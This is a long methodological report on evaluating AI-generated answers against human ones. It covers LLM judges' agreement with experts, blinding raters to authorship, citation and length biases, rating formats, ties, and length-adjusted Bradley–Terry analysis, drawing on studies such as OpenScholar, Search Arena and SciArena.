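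Physicians often disagree about complex reasoning. In one of the reviewed projects, agreement was 0.47 between clinicians and a panel of LLMs, and 0.43 among the clinicians. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) gives a similar comparison for AI-written research reports, with five experts judging each of ten pairs. GPT-5.5 matched an individual expert's choice 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other 58% of the time.

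That does not make GPT-5.5 a better judge than an expert, because a judge that usually sides with the majority will agree with the experts more often than they agree with one another, even if the majority is wrong. For example, if four of five experts prefer report A, two experts chosen at random agree 60% of the time, but a judge that picks A agrees with 80% of the experts. GPT-5.5's 68% is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 80%, because there were only ten pairs.

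In law, how closely LLMs agree with experts varies with the model and the task. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026), three legal experts rated lists of sentencing factors drawn from 200 Chinese cases. The Chinese model Qwen3-32B agreed with them more closely than GPT-4o did, perhaps because its training data included more Chinese law. In *AppellateGen* (2026), four experts checked an LLM judge on 50 appeal cases. Its scores correlated more strongly with theirs on whether the verdict was consistent (0.77) than on whether the facts were (0.45). *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) used one expert and 30 documents, and its confidence intervals were too wide to show whether the LLMs agreed with the expert at all.

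A study that uses several LLMs as raters still needs experts. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) tested 12 models on replies to hateful posts. When comparing two replies to the same post, OLMo 2 32B agreed with the experts more than any other model did, but its average kappa was only 0.11 with them, compared with 0.39 with the other models. A researcher who looked only at agreement among the models would have been too confident in all of them.

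Models from the same family may also share gaps in their knowledge, so an LLM judge can miss a related model's errors. Li and colleagues found that 27 of the 49 medical studies used only GPT models as judges. Thirteen studies involved no human experts, and the other 36 involved a median of three experts. Only 13 studies tested the judge for any kind of bias.

An LLM is more useful as an addition to the panel. It can rate every answer while experts rate a random sample, which shows where the two differ. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, 2025) use such a sample to correct the LLM's ratings. They assume that the LLM's underlying score equals β × the human score + γ × X, where X is a feature such as length. They use the human ratings to estimate β and γ, then calculate the score a person would probably give from the LLM's score. Suppose β is 1 and the LLM adds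 0.3 for every 100 words. If it scores one answer 0.5 higher than another that is 200 words shorter, the correction subtracts 0.6 from the longer answer's lead, so the shorter answer scores 0.1 higher.

The method improved agreement with human ratings on two general collections of prompts. But it can correct only for features the researchers measure. If the judge fails to detect an invalid build command, adjusting for length will not reveal the error, so an engineer still has to check the command.

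## Hiding where each answer came from

Experts who know who wrote an answer may judge the author along with the text. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, tested this with 30 pairs of passages that retell the same small story, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau and the other by GPT-4. The 556 participants chose the passage that better matched a given style. They chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% when the researchers swapped the labels.

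The effect of labelling an answer as human or AI varies with the subject and the raters. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people found the same advice more reliable and empathetic when its label named a human author, but no easier to understand. In *Human or machine?*, translations averaged 13.67 out of 15 for quality with a human label and 12.35 with an AI label. But in *Know Your Author* (2026), labels made no reliable difference to ratings of short stories.

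Software engineers may be influenced less by AI labels than by the author's seniority. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned notes on the author's job level and use of AI. The AI note had no detectable effect, though some engineers may not have noticed it. Almost all the engineers in the study (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves. They did rate code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when its author was listed as junior. A Mozilla engineer might likewise rate a reply more highly on seeing a senior colleague's name.

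A label can also change how people read. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners and found that they looked at human-written code for longer when it was labelled as LLM-generated, but did not inspect it more thoroughly.

Many evaluations do not report whether raters knew where each answer came from, so readers cannot tell whether that knowledge could have affected the ratings. Of the 142 healthcare studies reviewed in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, 41 reported blinding, 20 were unblinded and 80 gave no information on blinding.

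### The procedure

1. Give each answer a random code and remove names, chat handles and revealing file names. Check the text too. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which compared AI models with professionals, the team cleaned the file names but left the text alone, and the model Grok occasionally called itself Grok.
2. Shuffle the answers separately for each question. Otherwise a rater who recognises one human answer can find all the others by their position. Three answers have six possible orders, so a study with 48 questions can use each order eight times.
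3. Give all the answers the same font, spacing and treatment of code. Fix the rules in advance, for example that bullet points become sentences, and apply them to every source. Then have an engineer check that the changes have not broken any commands.
4. Send each answer to a rater who wrote neither the answer nor the question, since someone who asked a question in a chat room may remember the reply. In *OpenScholar* (2024), 12 of the 16 expert raters had also written answers, so the team assigned them questions from other groups. The same rule would have spared the Firefox engineer from rating their own hurried reply.
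5. After a rater has finished all the ratings, lock the scores, show the answers again and ask which source wrote each one. Ask how sure the rater is and what gave it away. Asking earlier would encourage raters to look for signs of machine writing in the remaining answers.

### Why removing labels is not enough

In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) hid who wrote each plan more carefully than most studies do. For each of eight research projects, a human researcher and three LLMs each wrote a one-page plan on the same template. GPT-4o corrected the spelling and grammar of the human plans, and all 32 plans had the same format. Four physicists still correctly identified 79% of the machine plans and 72% of the human ones.

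The physicists often took citations, first-person phrasing and insider jargon such as "blobs" as signs of a human author. They took tidy five-step structures, round-number timelines and missing citations as signs of a machine. These clues were unreliable, and the physicists sometimes disagreed about whether a feature pointed to a human or a machine.

Raters can also identify a source more easily when they know the author's writing. In *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026), all seven respondents from a small writing class correctly distinguished their instructor's feedback from that of two language models. Students in a larger course identified the source correctly about 70% of the time. Engineers who have read a colleague's chat messages for years may recognise that colleague from a single sentence, so the form should let raters mark any answer whose author they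 recognise.

People who often use LLMs for writing can be very good at spotting machine text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked five such people to classify 300 articles, half of them written by models from 2024. Their majority vote misclassified only one article, and paraphrasing the machine articles did not hide them. Four people who did not use LLMs for writing flagged 57% of the machine articles in one batch as machine-written, along with about 52% of the human ones. They did little better than chance but rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Engineers reading a one-paragraph reply for its technical content have fewer clues to its source and less reason to look for them.

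Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies and concluded that people generally do little better than chance at telling AI-generated content from human work. Only two of the 24 estimates for text were clearly above 50%. But Ramos used the number of raters as the sample size, however many texts each one judged, so results from small panels could hardly ever count as clearly above 50%. Even the results of two admissions raters who identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy did not. In another of the reviewed studies, people identified their chat partner correctly 85% of the time if they had been warned that it might be an AI, compared with 52% if they had not, which supports leaving the question about sources until the end.

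LLM judges may be even harder to blind. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro identified the source of all 32 physics plans. They also scored the machine plans about one point higher than the human ones on a five-point scale, while the physicists scored the two groups almost equally.

### How far to edit the answers

Chat replies contain many clues that a person wrote them, such as typing errors, sentence fragments and remarks about being on the phone. Correcting the typing errors usually does little harm. Removing "I think" or "not sure, but" is riskier, because the asker uses those words to judge how far to trust the answer. Making all the answers the same length changes their comprehensiveness and conciseness, two of the qualities the raters are supposed to judge.

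Having an LLM tidy the human answers can change them even more. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, asked an LLM to improve popular Reddit comments about self-discipline with small edits that kept the writer's voice. The comments' average length rose from 113 to 317 words. The edited comments ranked best overall against three other sets of edited advice, two of which had started as GPT-4o answers. A team that prepared its human baseline this way would be testing the joint work of a person and a model.

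It is safer to remove the obvious giveaways by fixed rules, leave the rest alone and measure how often raters guess the source.

### What the guesses mean

*Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (Zeinali, O'Neil and colleagues, 2026) compared human and LLM versions of the plans for storing and sharing research data that the US National Institutes of Health requires with grant applications. Twenty-one people, many of them data librarians, each read one plan from a real application, one by GPT-4.1 and one by Llama 3.3. They answered a question about overall satisfaction and said whether they thought a person or an LLM had written each plan. Only three correctly identified the GPT-4.1 plan as LLM-written, while 15 were right about the Llama plan and 14 about the human one.

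| Author of the plan | Thought a person wrote it | Satisfied or very satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| Human applicant | 14 of 21 | 9 of 21 |
| Llama 3.3 | 6 of 21 | 4 of 21 |

The guesses were far from random, even though 32 of the 63 (51%) were right overall, about what perfect blinding would produce. If all 21 readers had tossed a coin for the GPT plan, there would be less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of three or fewer being right. The readers seem to have noticed a real difference between the plans but often guessed the wrong author from it. Studies should therefore report guesses for each source separately.

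The more satisfied readers were with a source's plans, the more often they thought a person had written them. They may have assumed that good plans were human, or they may have rated plans more generously when they thought a person had written them. The same problem affects a study of mental health advice by Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*. After the team removed bullet points and other signs of AI writing, 43 clinicians guessed the source correctly only 45% of the time. But they rated answers they believed were an expert's 4.12 out of 5 for emotional empathy, and answers they believed were a machine's 2.42. The team calls this a bias towards experts, but it could equally mean that clinicians expected machines to sound cold and attributed the cold answers to them. Experiments that assign labels at random avoid this ambiguity.

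Raters can prefer a machine's answer even when they recognise it as one. In an earlier part of their research, Kumar and colleagues asked 161 people, including teachers, coaches and human-resources staff, to rank advice from Reddit, GPT-4o and GPT-5. The participants saw no labels and guessed the sources only at the end. They flagged about one in five human comments as AI-generated, and the models' answers far more often, but still ranked the models' answers higher.

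The number of options also affects how often raters identify the source correctly by chance. In *The Perfection Paradox*, Ahmad, Macvean and colleagues (2026) showed 16 experts three designs for a software interface and asked which one an AI had produced. Three experts were right, which the article describes as significantly below chance. But a random guess among three designs is right a third of the time, and if all 16 experts had guessed at random, there would be about a 17% chance of three or fewer being right.

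Researchers can use raters' guesses about the source to estimate how much a failed blind might matter. If a panel reacted to authorship as strongly as Haverals and Martin's participants did, and identified the source correctly on 75% of questions and wrongly on the rest, the machine's win rate would be about 0.75 × 47.8 + 0.25 × 61.5 = 51.2%. With half the guesses correct it would be 54.7%, so recognition would lower the machine's win rate by about three points. The true effect is probably smaller, because a private guess is less certain than a printed label. An error of that size might erase a two-point lead but would be far too small to erase a 20-point one.

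### The physicians who rated with and without labels

Blinding seemed to make no difference in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, a study published in March 2026. Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) asked five hospital physicians to rate answers about difficult cases from GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence. The physicians knew which system wrote each answer in the first stage but not in the second. The median rating was 4 out of 5 in both stages (p = 0.90).

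However, much more than the labels changed between the two stages.

| | Sources known | Sources hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 25 | 25 different ones |
| Who questioned the models | The physicians, with up to ten questions per case | Researchers |
| Editing | None | Same layout, length and language style |
| Human answer | None | One per case, written by a researcher without AI |

Being able to ask follow-up questions might have raised the first set of ratings by half a point, and knowing that a machine wrote the answers might have lowered them by the same amount. The median would then have stayed the same even though the labels affected the ratings. With only five physicians, the study could also have missed a small effect.

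In the blinded stage, the physicians rated the human answers higher than the models' for reliability, new information and clarity, although the overall scores did not differ significantly. The raters knew that one of the four answers to each case was human, but the article reports no test of whether they could tell which.

To isolate the effect of labels, the team could have shown one saved set of answers to a larger panel and told only half the raters where each answer came from.

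### Citations

Citations are the hardest clue to deal with because they are also part of what retrieval offers. An answer that links to Mozilla's build documentation probably came from a retrieval system, but the link also lets the asker check the advice. Removing the link helps keep raters from guessing the source, but it also removes a feature the study may be meant to test.

Leaving citations in also causes a problem, because people give answers credit for citations that don't support them. In *Search Arena* (2025), users preferred answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with preference as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even if the researchers had picked the citations at random from earlier queries. Experts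 may not be much more careful. In the physician study, 65% of o1's citations did not exist, but this did not seem to reduce the physicians' satisfaction.

Researchers have three main ways to handle the problem.

Researchers can show one group of raters the answers with citations and another group the same answers without them. If retrieval wins 55% of comparisons without citations and 68% with them, displaying citations adds 13 percentage points. Feng and colleagues found an increase of this kind for OpenEvidence. The method shows how much citations matter to raters, but not whether the increase comes from better sources, the mere presence of links or raters recognising the system. It also requires twice as many ratings.

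Researchers can ask every answerer for citations and print them all in the same neutral format, such as a title and a link at the end. This keeps the citations and better hides who wrote each answer, but a general LLM may invent its references. In the 2024 OpenScholar study, when GPT-4o was asked for citations without retrieval, 79% of the papers it cited in computer science and 95% in biomedicine did not exist. Raters who follow a few dead links will soon work out which answer came from the general LLM, but deleting the invented references would hide a serious fault. Asking for citations also changes the human baseline, since people in a chat room seldom provide them.

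The third option is to remove citations from the answers before the main ratings and have someone else check them without knowing who or what wrote each answer. The checker opens each link and records whether the document exists and supports the claim. This finds errors that raters could easily miss. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) audited citations from search-augmented models and found that 30.6% distorted their sources. But a separate check cannot measure how much askers value seeing a source.

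Sometimes a link is the whole answer, as in the human reply about Firefox code reviews, and removing it would leave nothing to rate. The rules should keep links that the asker requested, whether a person or a model wrote the answer, and remove only those offered as evidence.

For a team deciding whether to add retrieval, the separate check is the best default because it protects the main ratings and tests the citations directly. If the team can collect more ratings, it can show the citations to a second group of raters for a random quarter of the questions. Neutral citations suit subjects such as literature reviews, where readers expect every answer to include references.

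## Criteria, rating scales and the effect of length

As the first section explained, the top-ranked source can depend on whether ratings are absolute or comparative. To compare four common rating formats, suppose an engineer reads three answers to each of ten questions and privately grades each from 1 (useless) to 5 (excellent).

| Questions | Human | General LLM | Retrieval-augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
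| 1 to 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 to 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 and 10 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

If the engineer calls any answer with a grade of 3 or more "helpful", the formats would give these results.

| Format | Human | General LLM | Retrieval-augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no: helpful | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Five-point scale: mean | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Pairwise: human against retrieval (2 ties) | 3 wins | not compared | 5 wins |
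| Best of three | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The human answers are always adequate but seldom the best, so they score highest on yes-or-no ratings but do worse when the engineer has to choose one answer. The same pattern could explain why the Firefox engineers rated human answers as helpful most often but chose the retrieval-augmented ones more often.

Yes-or-no boxes are quick to fill in, but the result depends on how strict the rater is. An engineer who ticked only answers worth a 5 would tick none of the human answers and five of the retrieval-augmented ones. A five-point scale preserves more detail, but one rater may give a 3 where another gives a 4. Pairwise choices avoid that problem because raters only say which answer is better. However, three answers require three comparisons, and the preferred answer may still be poor.

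Choosing the best of three answers takes only one decision, but similar answers can split the vote. If two machine answers both beat the human answer on the same 60 of 100 questions and each is chosen as best on 30 of them, the human answer comes first with 40 choices, despite losing to each machine answer 60 to 40. In the Firefox study, the engineers chose retrieval as most helpful on 46.5% of questions and unaided GPT-4o on 23%. They did not say which of the other two answers they preferred when they chose GPT-4o, so retrieval's win rate against the human answers could be anywhere from 46.5% to about 70%. Ranking all three answers would have settled this with one extra decision per question.

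### What ties change

*Search Arena* uses votes from a public website where people compare two models' answers to their own questions. One test compared a model without web search to various models with it. In 315 votes, the models with search won 126, lost 90 and tied 99. Their win rate was 40% of all votes, 58% excluding ties, or 56% counting each tie as half a win. A report should give the wins, ties and losses so that readers can compare it with studies that treat ties differently.

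Forcing raters to choose can change the winner. On the same organisation's general chat site, people compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search. The version with search won 143 votes, the version without it won 156, and 245 votes (45%) were ties. If the site had not allowed ties, and 60% of the people who voted for a tie had instead picked the version with search because it looked more thorough, that version would have won 290 to 254.

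A tie can mean that both answers are good or that both are bad. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected researchers' votes on answers to questions about scientific papers, with separate options for "tie" and "both bad". Of 20,832 votes, 1,746 were ties and 587 were "both bad". The distinction matters to a team choosing between systems, which can pick the cheaper one if both answers are good but should use neither if both are bad.

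### Ranking 25 programming hints

Pairwise choices are especially useful when there are many answers to the same question. In *Howzat?*, Brown, Weill-Tessier and colleagues (2024) used them to rank hints for beginners stuck on a Java program. For each piece of student code, four LLMs each wrote one hint from each of five prompts, and five of the researchers, all experienced teachers, wrote one hint each, for a total of 25. Neither the models nor the researchers were given the exercise the student was attempting.

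Java educators then saw two hints at a time, without being told their sources, and had to pick the better one, with no ties allowed. In this method, called comparative judgement, software combines the choices of several judges into a single ranking. Twenty-five hints make 300 possible pairs, but the software mostly presented closely matched pairs, so about 250 comparisons were enough for each piece of code. The team used a total of 35 judges to rank the hints for four pieces of code. The reliability of the rankings, which reflects how far the judges shared the same order, was 0.73, 0.76, 0.76 and 0.60. Researchers usually consider 0.7 sufficient.

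GPT-4's hints had the highest average rank and the researchers' hints came second, ahead of GPT-3.5, Gemini and Mixtral-8x7B. All four models date from April 2024 or earlier. The prompt mattered about as much as the model, and GPT-4 did poorly with one of the five prompts.

Length predicted a hint's rank better than anything else the team measured. Hints of 80 to 160 words ranked four or five places higher than shorter or longer ones. The team scored each factor's importance by how much worse their predictions of rank became without it. Length scored 23.9, while whether the hint was partly incorrect scored 5.5.

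The judges may have missed some errors, most of which were subtle. They took an average of 46 seconds to choose between two hints totalling 500 words, which would take about 126 seconds to read at a normal speed. Brown and colleagues point out that judges saw the same hints several times and could reject an overlong hint without finishing it. That is a fair defence of the ranking as a measure of what teachers like, but it also makes a high rank weak evidence of correctness.

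Which answer is better also depends on the task. One student's program was supposed to check whether a word reads the same backwards, but its loop ran only while a counter equalled zero. Teachers gave the top rank to a hint that pointed to that condition and included the question "Is that what you intended?" They ranked last a hint that gave the correct fixes outright. They had good reason to, because they want students to think, but a Firefox developer with a broken build would probably prefer the fixes.

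A ranking of hints does not show whether any of them are useful. Brown and colleagues therefore also asked the judges whether the hints were better than no hint, and the judges generally thought that most were. Any study that relies on choices between answers should include an absolute question like this. With only three answers per question, a yes-or-no rating of each answer followed by a ranking of all three would be enough, and the adaptive software is unnecessary.

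### The halo effect

Raters who score an answer on four criteria may not make four separate judgements, because their overall impression of the answer can influence every rating. This is called the halo effect. For example, an engineer who is pleased to see a working command may tick "concise" without noticing two paragraphs of padding.

A simple model shows how strongly a rater's overall impression can link ratings of different qualities. Suppose each rating equals the quality being rated plus h times the rater's overall impression. If the qualities and the impression are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between the ratings of any two qualities is h² / (1 + h²), which is 0 when h is 0, 0.5 when h is 1 and 0.8 when h is 2. Ratings of helpfulness and conciseness can therefore be closely correlated even if helpful answers are no more concise than unhelpful ones.

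This also makes it hard to tell why people prefer an answer from ratings such as the Firefox study's, where "most helpful" and the overall preference had a correlation of 0.84. Suppose raters comparing two answers always prefer the longer one. When they are then asked which is more helpful, 90% of the time they name the one they preferred, because choosing the other would feel odd. If each answer is preferred half the time, the correlation is 0.8, even though helpfulness did not influence the preference.

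Having different people answer the two questions would remove the pressure to be consistent, but a common cause, such as correctness, could still make an answer seem both more helpful and preferable. To find a cause, researchers have to change the answers. For example, they could delete the background paragraph from an answer, show each version to a randomly chosen half of the panel, and see whether the preference changes.

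### OpenScholar and its long answers

The OpenScholar team tried a change of this kind. Their system searches 45 million open-access scientific papers, drafts an answer with citations, writes comments on the draft and revises it, sometimes after searching again. *OpenScholar* appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in *Nature* in February 2026.

Twelve doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote 108 questions, each requiring several papers to answer. They also wrote the human answers, spending about an hour on each, and could use search engines but not LLMs. Sixteen experts, including those 12, then compared the human answers with answers from three systems: GPT-4o without retrieval, OpenScholar with its own small model (OpenScholar-8B), and OpenScholar with GPT-4o. Each expert saw one human and one machine answer, scored both on several qualities and chose one or declared a tie, which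 took about five minutes per pair. The table gives the preprint's results, with the difference from the human answers in brackets.

| | GPT-4o alone | OpenScholar-8B | OpenScholar with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation (1 to 5) | 4.63 (+0.4) | 3.82 (−0.3) | 4.47 (+0.8) |
| Coverage (1 to 5) | 4.06 (−0.2) | 4.30 (+0.7) | 4.38 (+0.9) |
| Relevance (1 to 5) | 4.50 (−0.1) | 4.00 (−0.4) | 4.30 (0.0) |
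| Rated useful | 69.7% (−13.9) | 72.1% (+8.7) | 80.0% (+22.5) |
| Won against human | 31.9% | 50.8% | 70.0% |
| Tied | 13.8% | 12.3% | 6.8% |
| Lost | 54.2% | 36.9% | 23.2% |

The scores show that the halo effect was not overwhelming. The experts rated OpenScholar-8B's answers as less organised and less relevant than the human ones, but preferred them more often than not, apparently because they covered more. When the team examined 59 of the experts' written explanations, coverage was the most common reason (29%), followed by relevance (23%), organisation (12%) and citations (9%).

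The win rates are easy to misread. Scientists preferred OpenScholar-8B's answers in 51% of comparisons and the human answers in 37%, so OpenScholar-8B won 58% of the comparisons that were not ties. The University of Washington's *OpenScholar matches human experts in synthesizing and citing scientific research* reports the 51% figure, which sounds like a draw on its own. Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), a press release, describes the answers as "more helpful" than the experts' 50% to 70% of the time, but those figures are overall preferences, and the experts rated usefulness separately.

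The results do not measure what retrieval alone adds to GPT-4o, because OpenScholar also revises its drafts and the experts did not judge GPT-4o with ordinary retrieval. The team tested that version automatically on 100 computer science questions, mainly by having another LLM check for points that experts had listed. GPT-4o scored 45.0 alone, 52.4 with ordinary retrieval and 57.7 with the full OpenScholar system. Ordinary retrieval accounted for a little over half of the gain on that test, but the proportion could be different for expert preference.

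The share of human answers that the experts rated useful also varied with the system they were compared against. Subtracting the differences in the table gives about 84% against GPT-4o, 63% against OpenScholar-8B and 57.5% against OpenScholar with GPT-4o, although the human answers came from the same set of 108 each time. Some of the drop may be due to different experts doing the ratings, but a competent answer probably also seems less useful beside a fuller one. Researchers who want to know how many answers are useful on their own should show them one at a time.

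The OpenScholar answers were also much longer than the human ones. According to the preprint, they were 2.0 times as long with the small model and 2.4 times as long with GPT-4o. The *Nature* version has the same headline preferences (51%, 70% and 31%) but different lengths, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026). That article gives averages of 1,447 and 706 words for the two OpenScholar systems and 424 for the human answers, or ratios of about 3.4 and 1.7.

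To test whether length explained the result, the team picked 50 questions at random and had GPT-4o summarise the answers from OpenScholar with GPT-4o in under 300 words. The summaries averaged about 333 words, close to the length of the human answers. Experts preferred the summaries to the human answers or judged the two tied in 75% of cases, compared with 76.8% for the full-length answers.

This is good evidence that the experts were not just rewarding the number of words. If they had been, the lead should have largely disappeared. But the test leaves several possibilities open:

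- The preprint does not divide the 75% into wins and ties. The full-length answers won 70% and tied 6.8%, while the summaries could have won 55% and tied 20%, which would be a much smaller lead.
- With 50 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 87%, so the true figure could have fallen by more than ten points.
- GPT-4o rewrote the machine answers and nobody rewrote the human ones. A second pass may have improved the writing enough to make up for the lost detail.
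- The team shortened only the answers from OpenScholar with GPT-4o. OpenScholar-8B had a smaller lead to lose.

The rewriting may have helped, since the summaries averaged 4.6 for both coverage and relevance, compared with 4.38 and 4.30 for the full-length answers. A summary cannot cover more than the text it summarises, so the experts may have found the important points easier to see, or a good overall impression may have raised the coverage score. The 50 questions may also have been easier than the rest. A stronger test would have GPT-4o rewrite the human answers under the same rules, then compare each original with its rewrite.

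The experts often wrote that both the summaries and the human answers needed more detail, so some of the extra length was probably useful for a literature review.

### Verbose but easier to read

Extra length can be less welcome when someone needs a specific fix. In *When LLMs Over-Answer* (July 2026), Hu, Chen and colleagues studied questions about hardware description languages such as Verilog, which engineers use to specify digital circuits. Nineteen engineers with one to three years' experience judged two answers to each of 363 Stack Overflow questions. One was the answer the asker had accepted, and the other came from Qwen3.5, DeepSeek-V4, GPT-5.4 or Gemini-3.1, which received the question with no instruction to be brief.

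| | Accepted human answer | LLM answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as redundant | 4.4% | 65.7% |
| Flagged as verbose | 5.8% | 69.1% |
| Preferred for readability (6.6% ties) | 35.1% | 58.3% |

"Redundant" meant that the part answering the question contained repeated, overlapping or off-topic solutions. "Verbose" meant the answer added unnecessary background or summaries. Since 69.1% of the LLM answers were verbose and 58.3% were preferred for readability, at least 27% were both. Engineers evidently do not always find a longer answer harder to read. They may have liked its headings and explanations even if they thought it was too long.

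However, the form showed the engineers the source of each answer. People who expect chatbots to ramble may be quicker to flag a chatbot's background paragraph than a person's. This could have widened the 63-point gap in verbosity, though it is unlikely to explain all of it. Usually only one engineer judged each question. A second person rechecked a subset and agreed on 91.5% of the ratings (kappa 0.84), but both could have had the same bias if the second person also saw the sources.

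Readability ratings also do not measure overall preference. Hu and colleagues did not ask the engineers which answer they would rather receive, and did not run the code. They did ask whether the LLM's answer covered the main point of the accepted one, and 49% of the LLM's answers did not fully do so. Some of those answers may have given a different solution that works, so this does not mean that 49% were wrong.

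### Controlling for length

A study can limit answer length in advance, compare only answers of similar length, or adjust the results statistically. Each method can remove some of what makes an answer good.

A length limit is easy to explain and suits a setting such as a chat room, where long replies are a nuisance. But it favours sources that can fit the important points into that space. If a build command needs a safety warning that doesn't fit, the limit makes the answer worse. Model answers don't always keep to limits either, as the 333-word OpenScholar summaries show. The limit should match the one the real system would use, and the team should check word counts before the ratings begin.

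In a length-stratified analysis, researchers report results separately for comparisons in which a source's answer was longer and those in which it was shorter. Feng and colleagues did this for OpenEvidence, which kept its lead in both groups. But the two groups may contain different kinds of questions. In *Search Arena*, answers averaged 168 words when the user wanted a simple fact and 393 when the user wanted an analysis. If a system wins 70 of the 80 comparisons in which its answer is longer but only 8 of the 20 in which it is shorter, raters may prefer longer answers, or the system may write short answers when it has little information on the subject. And if a system's answers are nearly always longer than the human ones, the "shorter" group will contain very few comparisons.

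Statistical adjustment uses all the comparisons at once. Zhao and colleagues applied a common version to SciArena, based on the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each source's strength from wins and losses. For two sources, it comes down to

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + γd

where p is the probability that a rater prefers the first source's answer, b is the difference in strength between the sources, d is the difference in length on a standardised scale, and γ is the effect of length. Zhao and colleagues estimated γ at 0.141 for the researchers who voted in SciArena. The estimate for the general public in *Search Arena* was 0.334. If two sources are equally strong, an answer that is longer by one unit would win about 53.5% of the time with the first value and 58.3% with the second. The researchers may care less about length, but Zhao and colleagues had also converted all answers to plain text,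 which might have reduced the appeal of the long ones.

For example, suppose a retrieval system wins 65% of comparisons when its answers are two units longer than the human ones. The left side of the equation is log(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62. If γ is 0.2, length accounts for 0.4 of that and b is 0.22, so we would expect the system to win about 55% of comparisons at equal length.

The calculation works only if the length difference varies. If the system's answers are always two units longer, b = 0.62 with γ = 0 and b = 0.22 with γ = 0.2 fit the results equally well, and the data cannot show which is right. The model also assumes that each extra unit of length has the same effect, but Brown and colleagues found that teachers liked medium-length hints best.

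Adjusting for length can also take away credit a source deserves. If an answer is longer because it includes the Rust setting that the human reply left out, the extra words make it better, and treating their effect as bias will understate the value of retrieval. The team should therefore report the unadjusted win rate first, since it describes the answers people would receive, with the adjusted rate beside it. If the two differ a lot, the team can pick a random quarter of the questions, shorten both sources' answers to them, and have experts compare the answers again.

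### Citations that do not support the text

Citations, like length, can raise preference for the wrong reasons. *Search Arena* used the same kind of model as the length adjustment, with citations in place of length. An LLM read the cited pages for about 800 conversations and labelled each citation as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Supporting and irrelevant citations had almost the same association with preference. SciArena's researchers seem to have distinguished better between the two.

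| Effect on preference | *Search Arena* (public) | *SciArena* (researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| More citations of any kind | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| More supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| More irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.15 (with contradicting ones) |
| More contradicting citations | Not significant | Counted with irrelevant ones |

The SciArena result is encouraging for studies with expert raters, but expertise may not be the only reason for the difference. Both models in a SciArena contest received the same 30 passages from scientific papers, so neither could win by citing more impressive sources. *Search Arena* users saw links to all kinds of websites, and they tended to favour answers that cited technology sites, blogs or social media and to disfavour those that cited Wikipedia. SciArena also grouped irrelevant citations with contradicting ones, so we cannot tell whether researchers penalised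 the merely irrelevant ones.

Neither analysis can prove that citations caused the preferences, since answers with more citations may differ in other ways. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested the effect of citations on trust in an experiment. In March 2024, 303 members of the public each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated how far they trusted the answers. The team randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one or five, and gave some of those who saw citations links taken from other people's questions. Even these random links increased trust, though less than relevant ones did, and five citations increased it no more than one.

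Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 83 checked at least one, but they checked links on only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (about 10%). They trusted the answers they checked less than the others. Ding and colleagues interpret checking as a sign of distrust, but some people may have lost trust after seeing an irrelevant link. Expert raters might check more often, especially if researchers ask them on the form to open at least one link per answer and record whether it supports the claim.

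## Analysing the ratings

In the Firefox study, the same engineer judged all three answers to a question, one from each source, so the ratings come in matched sets of three. An easy question tends to raise all three scores, and a strict engineer tends to lower them. Correia and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which does not account for this matching. The published counts are detailed enough to repeat the analysis with the matching included, which changes some of the results. The reworked figures in this section are this report's own calculations.

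### Counting the questions on which two sources differ

Correia and colleagues use a diagram to show how the "helpful" ticks for different sources overlap. We can calculate how many questions had each pattern of ticks from these overlaps and the total for each source.

| Sources ticked as helpful | Questions |
|---|---|
| All three | 22 |
| Human and retrieval | 10 |
| Human only | 5 |
| Unaided GPT-4o and retrieval | 2 |
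| Retrieval only | 2 |
| Human and unaided GPT-4o | 1 |
| Unaided GPT-4o only | 1 |
| None | 5 |

On 10 + 2 = 12 questions, the retrieval-augmented answer got a tick and the unaided GPT-4o answer did not. The reverse happened on 1 + 1 = 2 questions. On the other 34, either both answers got a tick or neither did, so those questions give no reason to favour either system.

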